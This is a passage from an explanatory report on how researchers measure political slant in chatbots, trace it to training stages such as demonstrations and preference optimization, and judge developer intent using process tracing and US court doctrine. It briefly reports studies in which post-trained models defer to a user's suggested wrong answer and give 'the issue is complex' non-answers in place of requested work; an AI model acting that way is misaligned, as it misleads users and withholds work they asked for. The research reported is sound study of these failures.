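The scale's zero point is a bigger problem. Khetan and Khetan gave the judges a deliberately balanced answer as a check, and the judges scored it +15.5 on average. The scoring rule probably explains much of this. It counts "nuanced pragmatism" as a liberal trait and "moral certainty" as a conservative one, so an answer that carefully weighs both sides gets liberal points for its tone. An answer with full marks for nuance and none for certainty would get 18.75 points from those two traits, whatever it concluded. The rule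 also moves blunt answers toward the conservative end. In the case where Grok scored −17.8, moral certainty accounts for 7.9 of those points.

If the balanced answer marks the true centre, the seven models lean left by 9 to 23 points instead of 25 to 39, which is still statistically significant for each. Grok leans right by 23 points, and because its spread between scenarios is unchanged, that result becomes significant too (p ≈ 0.003). Gemini's lower score of 14.2 would put it almost exactly at the new centre. The correction is rough because it relies on a single balanced answer and on the averages in one table.

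A left-wing score on these traits also doesn't mean that a model supports left-wing policies. Claude scored on the left but opposed a $25 minimum wage and a halfway house in the neighbourhood. None of the eight models approved of teaching gender theory in elementary schools. Khetan and Khetan also acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the model's values from those of the character it is playing.

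### Paired prompts

Researchers using paired prompts make the same request from opposite sides and compare the answers. eWeek's *Anthropic*, a news article about the method, illustrates it with "Argue why the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare" and the same request with "weakens". Researchers judge whether the model did equally good work on both, without having to decide which answer is right.

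Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, including requests for essays, stories and jokes. The prompts in each pair take opposing positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses. A pair fails if, for instance, the model writes three detailed paragraphs for one position and only bullet points for the other. The grader also recorded refusals and whether responses mentioned opposing views. The table gives the share of even-handed responses.

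| Model | Even-handedness | Ran with its system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | no |
| Grok 4 | 96% | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | no |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | yes |

The last column matters because Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably change the result. GPT-5 might have done better with one.

Anthropic wrote the test, trained Claude to be even-handed and used Claude as the grader, which is reason to suspect that the results favor Claude. But two competitors scored higher than Claude, and when GPT-5 graded a sample of the same answers, it agreed with Claude on 92% of them. Human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. The agreement between the AI graders shows that they apply the instructions consistently, but not that they are neutral, because models that learned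 from similar text could share a slant.

The two graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only said the issue was complex instead of doing what the user had asked. Claude graded such pairs as failures. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether such an answer counts as equal treatment. I would side with Claude, because a user who asks for an essay and is only told that the issue is complex has been treated worse than one who gets the essay.

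Later Claude models score higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from humorous stories and from requests to persuade the user. Changes to the test can also cause small differences between releases. In June 2026, Anthropic changed how it graded answers in unusual formats, and earlier models' scores moved slightly.

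An even-handedness score also doesn't show which side got the worse answer. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested a small Llama model on Anthropic's pairs, and it scored 82%. After they trained it on one-sided articles, some progressive and some conservative, its score fell to about 50%. It is reassuring that the test detected one-sidedness the researchers had deliberately introduced. But this one-sidedness ran in both directions, and a low score is evidence of a political slant only if the same side usually does worse.

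OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests for the direction of slant more explicitly. It uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from angry liberal through neutral to angry conservative. On immigration, the angry conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded", while the angry liberal one refers to "racist border militarization". GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 (best) to 1. The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models did about 30% better. Angry liberal questions reduced the objectivity of the answers more than angry conservative ones did.

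That difference suggests a slant, but OpenAI's liberal and conservative questions are not equivalent. In the milder versions on immigration, the liberal user asks why conservatives oppose immigrants crossing the southern border, and the conservative user asks for the biggest costs of an open border. The first question is about the other side's motives and the second is about evidence for the user's own side, so even a fair model would answer them differently. If the angry versions are mismatched in similar ways, some of the asymmetry may come from the questions.

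OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a hundred were political, for example, as many as 1% of political responses could show bias.

### Ratings by people

Using human raters avoids the problem that a model grader's own training may affect its ratings. In a study reported by Stanford, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had Americans read models' answers to political questions, such as whether to abolish the death penalty, and rate the answers' slant. More than 10,000 people took part, and they perceived nearly all of the 24 models as left-leaning, according to Khetan and Khetan's summary.

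Having people rate a model's answers for slant is the most direct test of how the answers come across, which is what accusers complain about. But raters' own politics affect their ratings, and someone who dislikes an accurate answer may call it slanted. Comparing ratings from Republicans and Democrats helps. If only Republicans see a left lean, their own views may be the cause, but it is stronger evidence if Democrats see it too, because they have less reason to see one that isn't there.

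Ratings of a standard set of answers don't show whether a model answers differently depending on who is asking. In the Algorithms+Elections audit, each of the 160 participants asked ChatGPT the same election questions twice with its memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges from different companies rated the answers without being told which setting had produced them. With memory on, answers shifted towards the user's own party by a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect is small and the result preliminary, but it means a test on a fresh account may miss part of what people see. Repeating the questions is worth copying in other tests because it shows how much the answers vary by chance.

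### The choice of zero

The results for Grok show how far apart the instruments can be.

| Instrument | Version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| User ratings (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall) | several xAI models | second-strongest perceived left lean |
| Paired prompts (Anthropic) | Grok 4 | 96% even-handed |
| Role-play (Khetan and Khetan) | Grok 4.1 | right of the other seven models |
| Forced choice of candidate (Bot Mutiny) | Grok 4.7 | Republican in 92% of answers |

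xAI changed its models between these tests, so some of the disagreement may reflect real changes. But the tests also measure from different zero points. A model can write equally good essays for both parties and still pick the same party every time someone makes it choose.

Public opinion is an obvious baseline for measuring a model's slant. In *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a dozen political scales and compared each model's answers with the models' own estimates of how a typical American adult would answer. ChatGPT and Perplexity leaned furthest left, and Gemini had no measurable lean. On one scale, from the Pew Research Center, the estimates came close to the real average, but survey data would have been a better baseline throughout.

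A model's slant can also be measured against the positions of political parties. As with the Danish candidate test, the result depends on the country used for comparison. This may be why the Chalmers study placed most of the models near the middle, while American tests place models from the same companies on the left.

Expert opinion can conflict with both. Nearly all climate scientists think that humans are warming the planet, but Republican voters are much less likely than Democrats to agree, so a model that follows the scientists will look left-wing next to the American public. On rent control, a model that follows most economists will look right-wing to many tenants. Neuman and colleagues object to calling every lean a "bias". They want to keep that word for distorted or closed-minded thinking, and to treat a preference for certain ethical principles as a legitimate difference of view.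 That is a reasonable distinction, but a well-argued preference for liberal principles is still a slant as defined here, because the definition doesn't require the model to be wrong.

Some people conclude that there is no neutral point to measure from. The makers of the Political Compass chose its centre in 2001, and Debevc and colleagues see no reason to think it matches average opinion in any particular society today. Using the average voter instead would require choosing a country and a date. If one party moves to the right, the midpoint between the parties moves too, and a model that hasn't changed measures as more left-wing. Anthropic concedes that political bias has "no agreed-upon definition".

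The argument holds for statements such as "this model is left of centre", which mean nothing until someone says whose centre is meant. It doesn't rule out measuring unequal treatment. If a model writes a strong essay in favour of a health law and a weak one against it, it has treated the two sides unequally wherever the centre lies. Comparisons between models don't depend on a centre either. On Khetan and Khetan's main averages, Grok is 33 to 46 points to the right of the other seven models, and those gaps stay the same wherever the zero point is set.

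Still, equal treatment doesn't remove political judgement, because somebody has to choose the pairs. "Argue that vaccines cause autism" and "argue that they don't" have the same form, yet few people want equally convincing essays. Both companies allow for such exceptions. Anthropic wants Claude to make the best case for "most viewpoints", and OpenAI penalizes one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". Choosing pairs is fairly easy for abortion or tax rates, because both sides accept that the other has a position worth stating. It is much harder when people disagree about whether a question is open at all, and a paired test on such a question will partly reflect the views of whoever wrote it.

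### A minimum standard

A claim that a model has a political slant should meet five conditions.

1. **Several instruments.** At least two should agree, and they should have different weaknesses. A questionnaire and a role-play test can both force a model off the fence, so paired prompts or human ratings make a better second test than another quiz.
2. **Varied wording.** The researchers should change the phrasing and the order of the options, and report how far the result moves. For a claim about users in several countries, they should change the language too.
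3. **A stated baseline.** They should say whether they measure against the public, the parties, experts or equal treatment. If a grader gives scores, they should check what it gives a balanced answer.
4. **A dated model version.** "Grok" is too vague, as the table above shows. The system prompt, the memory setting and the choice between the app and the developer interface all belong in the description.
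5. **Reported uncertainty.** This should cover repeated runs of the same question as well as differences between questions and wordings.

The claim "ChatGPT is left-wing" meets none of these conditions. Convovo's result meets some of them. In October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol, accessed through the developer interface and told to name one candidate, chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers about nearly 500 races. With that many races, the sampling error is small. But the result comes from one test and, as reported, one wording, so it needs a second test before it can support a general claim about the model's politics.

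## Tracing the slant to a particular training choice

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and it answers that immigration should continue. Several different causes could produce this same answer. The web text the model first learned from may have contained more arguments for immigration than against it. The people who wrote its demonstrations may have favoured immigration, or the raters may have given higher marks to answers that did. Refusal training may have taught the model to avoid harsh statements about migrants, leaving it with little to say against immigration. The model may also have been trained on a constitution that includes compassion as a principle, or given a system prompt that states which view to take.

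Several of these causes can also work together. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used AI classifiers to sort samples of the training data for three open models by political leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection. The ratio of left to right ranged from about 1.7 to 2.6 in the pre-training text. For OLMo 3, a model whose makers publish its data and intermediate versions, the ratio was 6.3 in the demonstrations and 4.5 in the preference data. Someone who finds that OLMo 3 leans left could therefore attribute the lean to any stage of its training and cite left-leaning data from that stage as evidence.

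OLMo 3's stances on eight policy issues also closely matched those in its training data, with correlations above 0.9 (1 is a perfect match). But the pre-training collections resemble one another even more closely, at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably also match a collection it wasn't trained on. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't show that changing the data would change the model.

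A training choice caused a slant if the slant would have been different had the developer changed only that choice. Researchers can rarely make that exact comparison, so they use approximations, which the table lists from weak to strong.

| Design | What researchers compare | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Across makers | Finished models from different companies or countries | Almost everything, because data, language and training all differ |
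| Before and after | A base model and its finished version | Which part of post-training made the difference |
| Checkpoints | One model at successive points in its training | Whether a stage's method or its data mattered |
| Retraining | Models that differ in one ingredient | Whether the result holds for larger models and other recipes |
| Intervention inside | One model, with and without a change to its internal state | Which training choice produced that state |

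Intervention comes last because it can show what produces an answer inside the model. Tracing that answer to a training choice also requires one of the other designs.

### Companies and countries

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) made the largest comparison across model makers in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, with prompts as plain as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, the same model read its description and rated how favourable the writer seemed towards the figure. This method avoids forcing models to pick from set answers, as a political quiz does.

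The models differed as most people would have predicted. Western models rated figures associated with equality and minority rights relatively favourably. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much higher than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. Among the American models, Google's Gemini favoured progressive figures more than xAI's Grok did.

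Buyl and colleagues write that they did not aim to identify causes, because most developers disclose too little about how they built their models. They didn't measure the creators' ideology either. Yet their paper's title suggests a cause, and Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, told readers that models "tend to adopt" the perspectives of the companies and countries that build them. Some of the results also fit the title badly. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models came out similar to xAI's, while Meta's resembled Google's, a grouping that most accounts of those companies' politics would not predict.

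Comparing Chinese models in Chinese with American models in English also changes both the model's origin and the language, and language alone can affect the answers. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to eight models in English and Mandarin. The models were more favourable to authoritarian leaders in Mandarin, although their training was the same in both cases. On a six-point scale, Llama 4 Maverick's agreement that "an insult to our honor should always be punished" rose from 1.33 in English to 3.00 in Mandarin.

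Buyl and colleagues found differences between regions after averaging over languages, so they suspect that design choices play a part. The possible choices they list include the selection of pre-training text, fine-tuning and RLHF. The company's decisions may well have caused the differences, but this finding doesn't show which decision was responsible.

### Before and after post-training

Comparing a base model with its finished version removes the differences between companies. Bladon and Bent, who found Qwen's shift towards China, saw six of their seven models move in the direction expected from the developer's home country or region. The exception was Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI, which moved slightly against China. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight. A test that also counts the size of the shifts gives a stronger result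 (p = 0.032). The evidence about Qwen is therefore much better than the evidence that post-training generally gives models their makers' national outlook.

Base models are also hard to question, because they haven't been trained to answer. Mistral's base model put only 0.04% of its probability on the two permitted answers, so its preference between them means very little. The other base models mostly chose one of the two, but Bladon and Bent concede that these models could have had preferences the test didn't reveal.

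Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in economics. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, they asked 20 models to predict findings from leading economics and finance journals. They focused on questions where supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces hiring. On these questions, 17 of the models were more accurate when the published finding matched what supporters of intervention would expect.

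They also tested the base models of two sizes of Qwen 3. The 14-billion-parameter base model was already 11.5 percentage points more accurate on findings that suited intervention, and post-training widened the gap to 16.4 points. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap grew from 9.9 to 20.3 points. So post-training can't have created the whole lean, although it roughly doubled it in the smaller model.

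A second measure also suggests that the base models already leaned towards intervention, even though their mistakes split almost evenly between the two sides and only the finished models' mistakes clearly favoured intervention. The test had 507 findings that suited intervention and 371 that suited the market. A model that was equally accurate on both would get more of the 507 wrong, so its mistakes should tend to favour the market rather than split evenly.

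Even a base model may contain traces of earlier post-training. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, point out that Alibaba used finished Qwen 2 models to filter the pre-training text for Qwen 2.5 and to write some of it. Decisions about how one generation should answer can therefore affect the next generation's base model. If Alibaba did the same for Qwen 3, some of the economic lean in its base models may come from the post-training of an older model. Bladon and Bent suspected something similar of GLM 4, whose supposed base model had stronger preferences between countries than the finished model.

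### Following the checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a model that its developer saves partway through training. Researchers can test a series of checkpoints to see when a bias appears.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a bias towards harmless options across the training stages of OLMo 3.1 Instruct. The bias stayed flat from the base model through the demonstrations, then jumped at direct preference optimization. This jump does not show that preference training as such caused the bias, because a related model, OLMo 3 Think, went through the same sequence of stages and never developed it. The Think model's preference data compared strong and weak reasoning, whereas the Instruct model's data compared chat answers and so taught it how an assistant should behave. The likely cause is therefore the content of the comparisons.

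Different biases also seem to form at different times. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints for social stereotypes, for example by comparing the probabilities a model assigned to "lazy" and "diligent" in a sentence about Italians. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the stereotypes formed in the first 7% of pre-training and changed little afterwards. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* reports that training OLMo 3 on demonstrations roughly doubled its measure of total bias, to 35.8%, and that later stages raised it to 51.5%.

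Neither study measured party politics, so neither can establish where a chatbot's political slant comes from. The closest evidence is from Ceron and colleagues, who tested OLMo 3 at several checkpoints on 239 statements from European voting guides. On each policy issue, the base model's answers already leaned the same way as those of later versions, and only the strength of the lean differed. Pre-training therefore seems to have set the direction, at least for this model. Its raters were not the source of the whole lean, though the raters or the demonstrations may have made it stronger.

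### Retraining with one ingredient changed

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did their own post-training on base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 with 3 to 8 billion parameters, varying the data and the algorithm. At each checkpoint they asked the model 550 questions on 11 contested topics. GPT-4o then judged how far each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

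The choice of demonstrations made a large difference. One set, WildChat, consists of real people's conversations with an OpenAI model, and the other, Alpaca, consists of machine-written tasks and answers. Training the smallest Llama on WildChat raised its probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, and that probability neared its peak within the first tenth of the training. Training the same base model on Alpaca made it no more neutral but raised its probability of a supportive answer by 15 points.

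People mostly use these datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, not to give it views on immigration. Yet 72% of the immigration examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive, and models trained on them learned the same stances. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat's neutrality comes from GPT-3.5, which wrote its answers. If they are right, OpenAI's decisions about how its chatbot should handle politics also influenced models that other people trained.

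Preference training on two standard datasets had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, which slightly understates it. On climate change, one algorithm raised support by 27 points and another by 20, more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration. They attribute the generally small changes to the data, because the preferred and rejected answers in most pairs differed in style or length but took much the same stance.

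To test this explanation, they had another model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They labelled the supporting answers as preferred in one version of the dataset and the opposing answers as preferred in the other. The text was identical in both versions, so any difference between the models trained on them had to come from the labels or from chance.

The result depended on the algorithm. With direct preference optimization, the Llama model became much more supportive of immigration when the labels favoured support, but moved only part of the way towards opposition when they favoured that. With PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm best known from RLHF, support changed by 0 points in one case and 2 in the other. PPO penalizes a model for straying from its starting point, and stances moved further when the researchers weakened the penalty. "Preference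 training" is therefore too broad a name for a cause, because the same judgements can shift a model's politics or barely change them, depending on the algorithm and the strength of the penalty.

Retraining a model once may not be enough, because chance affects the result. Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of a small model that differed only in the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. Their overall stereotype scores on one test were within 4 points of each other, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by as much as 19 points. If a researcher changed the training data and saw a 15-point shift on that measure, chance could easily explain it.

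The system prompt is much easier to test, since researchers can run the same model with and without it. For everything else, the cost of retraining limits most experiments to small models and public datasets. *Value Drifts* shows what demonstrations and preference data can do, but not how much each contributed to the politics of ChatGPT or Claude.

### Looking inside Llama

Each layer of a language model turns the text it reads into a long list of numbers. Tam used these numbers to study what post-training does to partisanship in Llama 3.1 8B. She took 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and trained a simple classifier to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones, using the finished model's numbers at layer 18 of 32. Given one tweet from each party, the classifier would score the Republican one as more Republican about 93% of the time. The classifier defines a direction inside the model,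 and texts further along it get more Republican scores.

Tam then had the base and finished models complete her 84 unfinished sentences, which covered history, science and everyday matters as well as politics. The base model's scores ranged from −0.5, for a sentence about the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), to 1.253, for one about the Heritage Foundation. The finished model's scores ranged from −0.011 to 0.388, less than a quarter of that spread. The base model completed the Heritage sentence in the foundation's own voice, while the finished model described the foundation as a conservative think tank and listed its positions.

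She also broke the internal numbers down into thousands of recurring patterns, called features. Five had recognizable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or progressive advocacy. Across the 84 sentences, these five were occasionally active in the base model but never in the finished one. The labels are rough, though, since the feature she associated with social justice was also active on sentences about a healthy breakfast and buying a car.

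Tam then added one of these features to each model's internal state while it was writing. When she added the anti-Biden feature, the base model called diversity programmes in the federal government "a joke". The finished model kept describing what the programmes are designed to do, even though adding the feature had shifted its internal partisan score by exactly the same amount. She concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place but cut its connection to what the model writes.

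"Cut" is too strong a word. In earlier work on the finished model, pushing along the whole partisan direction did reverse the model's stance, so the connection still exists, though it is evidently weaker than in the base model. This fits her other conclusion, that the model's neutrality is a "mask" that the right pressure can remove.

The fourfold reduction also needs careful interpretation, because the classifier learned its direction from the finished model. Tam warns that the base model's scores therefore can't count as measures of partisanship. If the base model represents the parties along a different direction, some of the spread that disappeared was not political. A second classifier, trained on the base model, would help settle this. The range also depends heavily on the Heritage Foundation sentence, which lies almost five standard deviations above the base model's average. The standard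 deviation is less sensitive to a single sentence, and it still fell by more than two thirds.

Even in the finished model, the partisan score partly measures style. The model's answers are balanced, yet nearly all of them score on the Republican side. Tam traces most of this offset to the average of the congressional tweets, and some of the rest to a feature for formal, numbered lists, which Republicans happened to use more often in her sample.

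Yahia and colleagues also tested whether structure survives post-training, but their method doesn't rely on a direction learned from one model. They scrambled the word for a social group in a sentence to remove the cue for the stereotype, then restored the model's original internal state at one point to see how much of its preference came back. States copied from the base model into the finished one restored the preference about as well as the finished model's own, and the same held in the other direction. This suggests that post-training leaves the internal basis of stereotypes largely intact. The models were much smaller than Tam's, though, and stereotypes may not behave like party politics.

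### How a paper changed its culprit

The first version of Tam's paper attributes the slant to RLHF. The term is in its subtitle, and the introduction says that comparing the base and finished models makes it possible to "isolate the effect of RLHF". The later version keeps the same main measurements but mostly uses the term "alignment training" instead, and it notes that Llama 3.1 had no reinforcement learning.

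Part of this is vocabulary, since some people use "RLHF" loosely for any training on human preferences, including direct preference optimization. But comparing a base model with its finished version could not have isolated the effect of RLHF, even in a model that had it, because the comparison covers all of post-training. The demonstrations are a serious candidate for the cause, because Bhatia and colleagues made a smaller Llama much more neutral on immigration by training it on demonstrations alone.

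Tam was studying the internals of a model whose developer had publicly described its training, and she still misidentified the cause at first. People who blame "the raters" for ChatGPT's politics usually know far less about how OpenAI trained it than Tam knew about the training of the model she studied.

### Opposite effects in the same model

Post-training can increase a bias instead of reducing it. Gupta and colleagues studied how easily irrelevant cues sway a model, such as a user who remarks, "I've grown to believe that C is the answer". They counted how often a model switched from the right answer to the wrong one the cue suggested. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B did this 11 times and the post-trained version about 5,950 times. Three other model families showed the same pattern, while Qwen 2.5's base model switched more often than its post-trained version. These are counts and not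 rates, so the base models may have had fewer right answers to lose, but that could hardly explain a 500-fold difference.

The internal evidence supports the same conclusion. In the base models that rarely gave way to the cues, Gupta and colleagues found only a faint trace of the cues' influence, and they estimate that post-training made it three to five times stronger. When they subtracted the corresponding direction from the finished models' internal states, 7–20% of the answers that the cues had made wrong became correct again, compared with under 5% for a random direction. The direction therefore helps cause the errors, but most of them remained after its removal.

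Post-training made this Llama model, the same one Tam studied, more balanced about politics and also far more willing to accept a user's suggestion. That willingness might undo some of the balance, since a model that defers to its user could tilt towards that user's party. Tam raises this possibility, but neither study tested it.

All of this internal work requires access to a model's parameters, which the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't release. Outsiders can only compare those chatbots with one another and try different system prompts through the developer interfaces. The companies could test the raters' influence without publishing the models. For example, OpenAI could give a model the same political test just before and just after preference training and release the answers. The public would learn more from those answers than from any comparison of finished chatbots.

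## Deciding whether the effect was intended

If OpenAI released those answers and they showed that preference training had moved a model to the left, the public would know much more about what caused the slant but little about whether OpenAI intended it. The company might have picked raters for their politics, or it might have picked them because they wrote good English and were available, without asking how they voted. The model's answers could be the same either way, so finding out which happened requires other evidence.

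Political scientists and American courts often have to infer from incomplete records why someone made a decision. Their methods also work for claims about AI.

### Process tracing

Process tracing explains an event by examining clues about how it came about. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts clues by whether a hypothesis would fail without them and whether they would be enough to confirm it. This scheme goes back to the political scientist Stephen Van Evera.

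Collier takes his examples from "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer, Straker, is found dead. The stable dog did nothing that night, which suggests that it knew whoever took the horse. This is a "straw in the wind", a clue that makes it a little more likely that Straker took the horse himself. Another man, Simpson, is suspected of killing Straker, but he could be guilty only if he had a possible weapon. This is a "hoop", a test that a hypothesis must pass to remain possible. Simpson had a heavy stick, so he remains a suspect, but many innocent people own one too, so this is only weak evidence that he is guilty.

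A "smoking gun" would confirm a hypothesis, but not finding one proves little because most culprits don't leave one. A "doubly decisive" clue, such as a clear video of the whole crime, would confirm one hypothesis and rule out the others.

According to a 2014 article in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, these tests draw informally on Bayesian logic, the mathematics of updating a belief on new evidence. The strength of a clue is its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of finding it if the hypothesis is true divided by the chance of finding it if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the odds on the hypothesis by this ratio gives the new odds. The percentages below are invented to show how the four tests differ.

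| Test | Chance of the clue if true | Chance if false | Odds if found | Odds if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | × 1.5 | × 0.67 |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | × 1.9 | × 0.1 |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | × 20 | × 0.81 |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | × 95 | × 0.05 |

A memo telling raters to favour one party would be very strong evidence that the company intended the effect. The lack of a leaked memo is only weak evidence that it didn't, because most memos never leak. It would be much stronger evidence if outside auditors had read all the company's instructions to raters and found no such memo, since they would probably have found one if it existed.

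### The odds on Moses's motive

The hypothesis is that Moses chose the height of the bridges at least partly to keep buses off the Southern State. Low bridges are a hoop test for this hypothesis, meaning that it fails without them but their presence doesn't confirm it. Lee Koppelman, the planner with the yardstick, treated them as a smoking gun, which would confirm it, although parkways in general had low bridges.

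The table gives illustrative likelihood ratios for two readers who both start from even odds. Other people could reasonably choose different numbers.

| Evidence | First reader | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| The bridges are low | 1 | 1 |
| They are lower than those on comparable parkways | 3 | 1.5 |
| Shapiro said Moses ordered it | 4 | 2 |
| A ban already kept buses off | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Final odds | 6 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
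| Probability | 86% | 50% |

The two readers accept the same facts but reach different conclusions because they weigh several of them differently. The sceptic gives half as much weight to the comparison with other parkways and to Shapiro, and somewhat more to the ban. The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. Someone who began by giving the story a 20% chance of being true would reach only 60% with the first reader's ratios.

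The table leaves out Arnold Vollmer, the landscape architect who reportedly said that cost determined the height. Giving his account a ratio of 1/2 would lower the first reader to 75% and the sceptic to 33%. A much lower ratio would be hard to justify, because Moses could have wanted both to save money and to keep buses out.

Caro also reported Shapiro's explanation that Moses wanted low bridges even with a ban in place because laws can be changed, but a bridge is hard to tear down. The ban counts against the story partly because it gave Moses less need for a second barrier. Shapiro's explanation answers that point, which makes the ban weaker evidence against the story, though still some evidence. The explanation is reasonable even if Shapiro is an unreliable witness, because anyone can see that repealing a ban is easier than rebuilding a road's bridges.

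The ban also suggests an innocent reason for the low bridges, since engineers had no need to pay for clearance that no permitted vehicle would use. Shapiro's remark doesn't address this. But Westchester's parkways had a similar ban and higher bridges, so the ban alone doesn't explain why Moses built lower. If the first reader raises the ratio for the ban from 1/2 to 3/4 for this reason, that reader's probability rises to 90%. If the sceptic raises it from 1/3 to 1/2, the sceptic's rises to 60%. Neither reader should raise the ratio for Shapiro's testimony as well, because the explanation comes from the same witness.

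All of this concerns motive. Someone who is 90% sure of the motive still needs to show that the bridges had the intended effect, and the ban remains just as strong a reason to doubt that they did.

### How American courts treat intent

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), a nonprofit developer wanted to build 190 homes for people with low and moderate incomes in a Chicago suburb where only 27 of the 64,000 residents were Black. The land was zoned for single-family houses, and the village board voted 6 to 1 against rezoning it. The refusal arguably affected minorities more, because they made up 18% of the Chicago area's population but 40% of the income groups said to be eligible for the homes.

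The justices held that to show a violation of the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, the challengers had to prove a discriminatory purpose, not just an unequal effect. That purpose had to be a "motivating factor" in the decision, but it didn't have to be the only or main one. The effect could be "an important starting point", but it would prove the purpose by itself only in rare cases where the pattern was too stark to explain any other way.

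In other cases, the Court said, judges should look at the history behind the decision and the events leading up to it. They should ask whether officials departed from their usual procedure or from the considerations they normally treated as important. Statements, minutes and reports from the time can also be highly relevant. The Court gave the example of a town that suddenly rezoned land to rule out apartments when it learned of plans for integrated housing. Arlington Heights, by contrast, had zoned the land for single-family houses since 1959, and its board had followed its usual procedure and relied on an established policy. The challengers lost their constitutional claim.

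Even with proof of a bad motive, the village could have defended its decision by showing that it would have refused anyway. The equivalent question about Moses is whether he would have built the bridges just as low if he had never thought about buses.

Two years later, the Court held that foreseeing a harm is not the same as intending it. Massachusetts gave military veterans priority over all other qualified applicants for civil service jobs. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney*, fewer than 2% of the state's veterans were women. A woman who had passed several exams sued after the state ranked her below male veterans with lower scores. She lost, 7 to 2. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that legislators could foresee the harm to women, but held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing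 a course at least partly "because of" its harmful effects, not merely "in spite of" them.

This matches the difference between intended and emergent effects. A developer that foresees a slant from its raters and accepts it acts in spite of the slant. But the Court's rule also covers a decision-maker who "reaffirmed" a course of action, so an accidental slant can become intended later if the developer discovers it, likes it and keeps it for that reason.

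The disparate-impact standard in employment law doesn't depend on intent. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a power company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate than white ones, and the company couldn't show that they measured ability to do the work. The Supreme Court ruled that they violated the Civil Rights Act of 1964, whatever the company's intentions. An employer can defend such a requirement by showing that it is necessary for the job.

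None of these rules directly governs a chatbot's politics, because the equal protection guarantee restricts governments and the employment law covers characteristics such as race and sex but not party. They are still useful models. A test based on *Feeney* would depend on whether a developer chose a training method because of its political effect. One based on *Griggs* would depend on whether the method produces a slant and, if so, whether the developer needs it for a legitimate purpose.

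### Ranking the evidence about a developer

The evidence about an AI company's purpose can be ranked roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal instructions and change logs | What the decision-makers asked for, when, and sometimes why | Outsiders rarely see them |
| Rater guidelines | Which answers the company wanted to reward | Raters may not have followed them |
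| Published aims | What the company publicly committed itself to | A company with a hidden aim could publish the same text |
| Staff testimony | What people said in private | Memories fade, and witnesses may have grudges |
| Staff politics | Which effects employees might have welcomed | It has no direct link to a decision |
| Outputs alone | That there is something to explain | The same outputs could be accidental |

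A change log is useful because it records the order of events. Suppose a company tests a model in March and finds it balanced, an executive complains in April that it is too kind to one party, and the company rewrites its rater guidelines in May to reward criticism of that party. Those three entries would be much better evidence of purpose than the finished guidelines, just as a sudden rezoning would have been in Arlington Heights.

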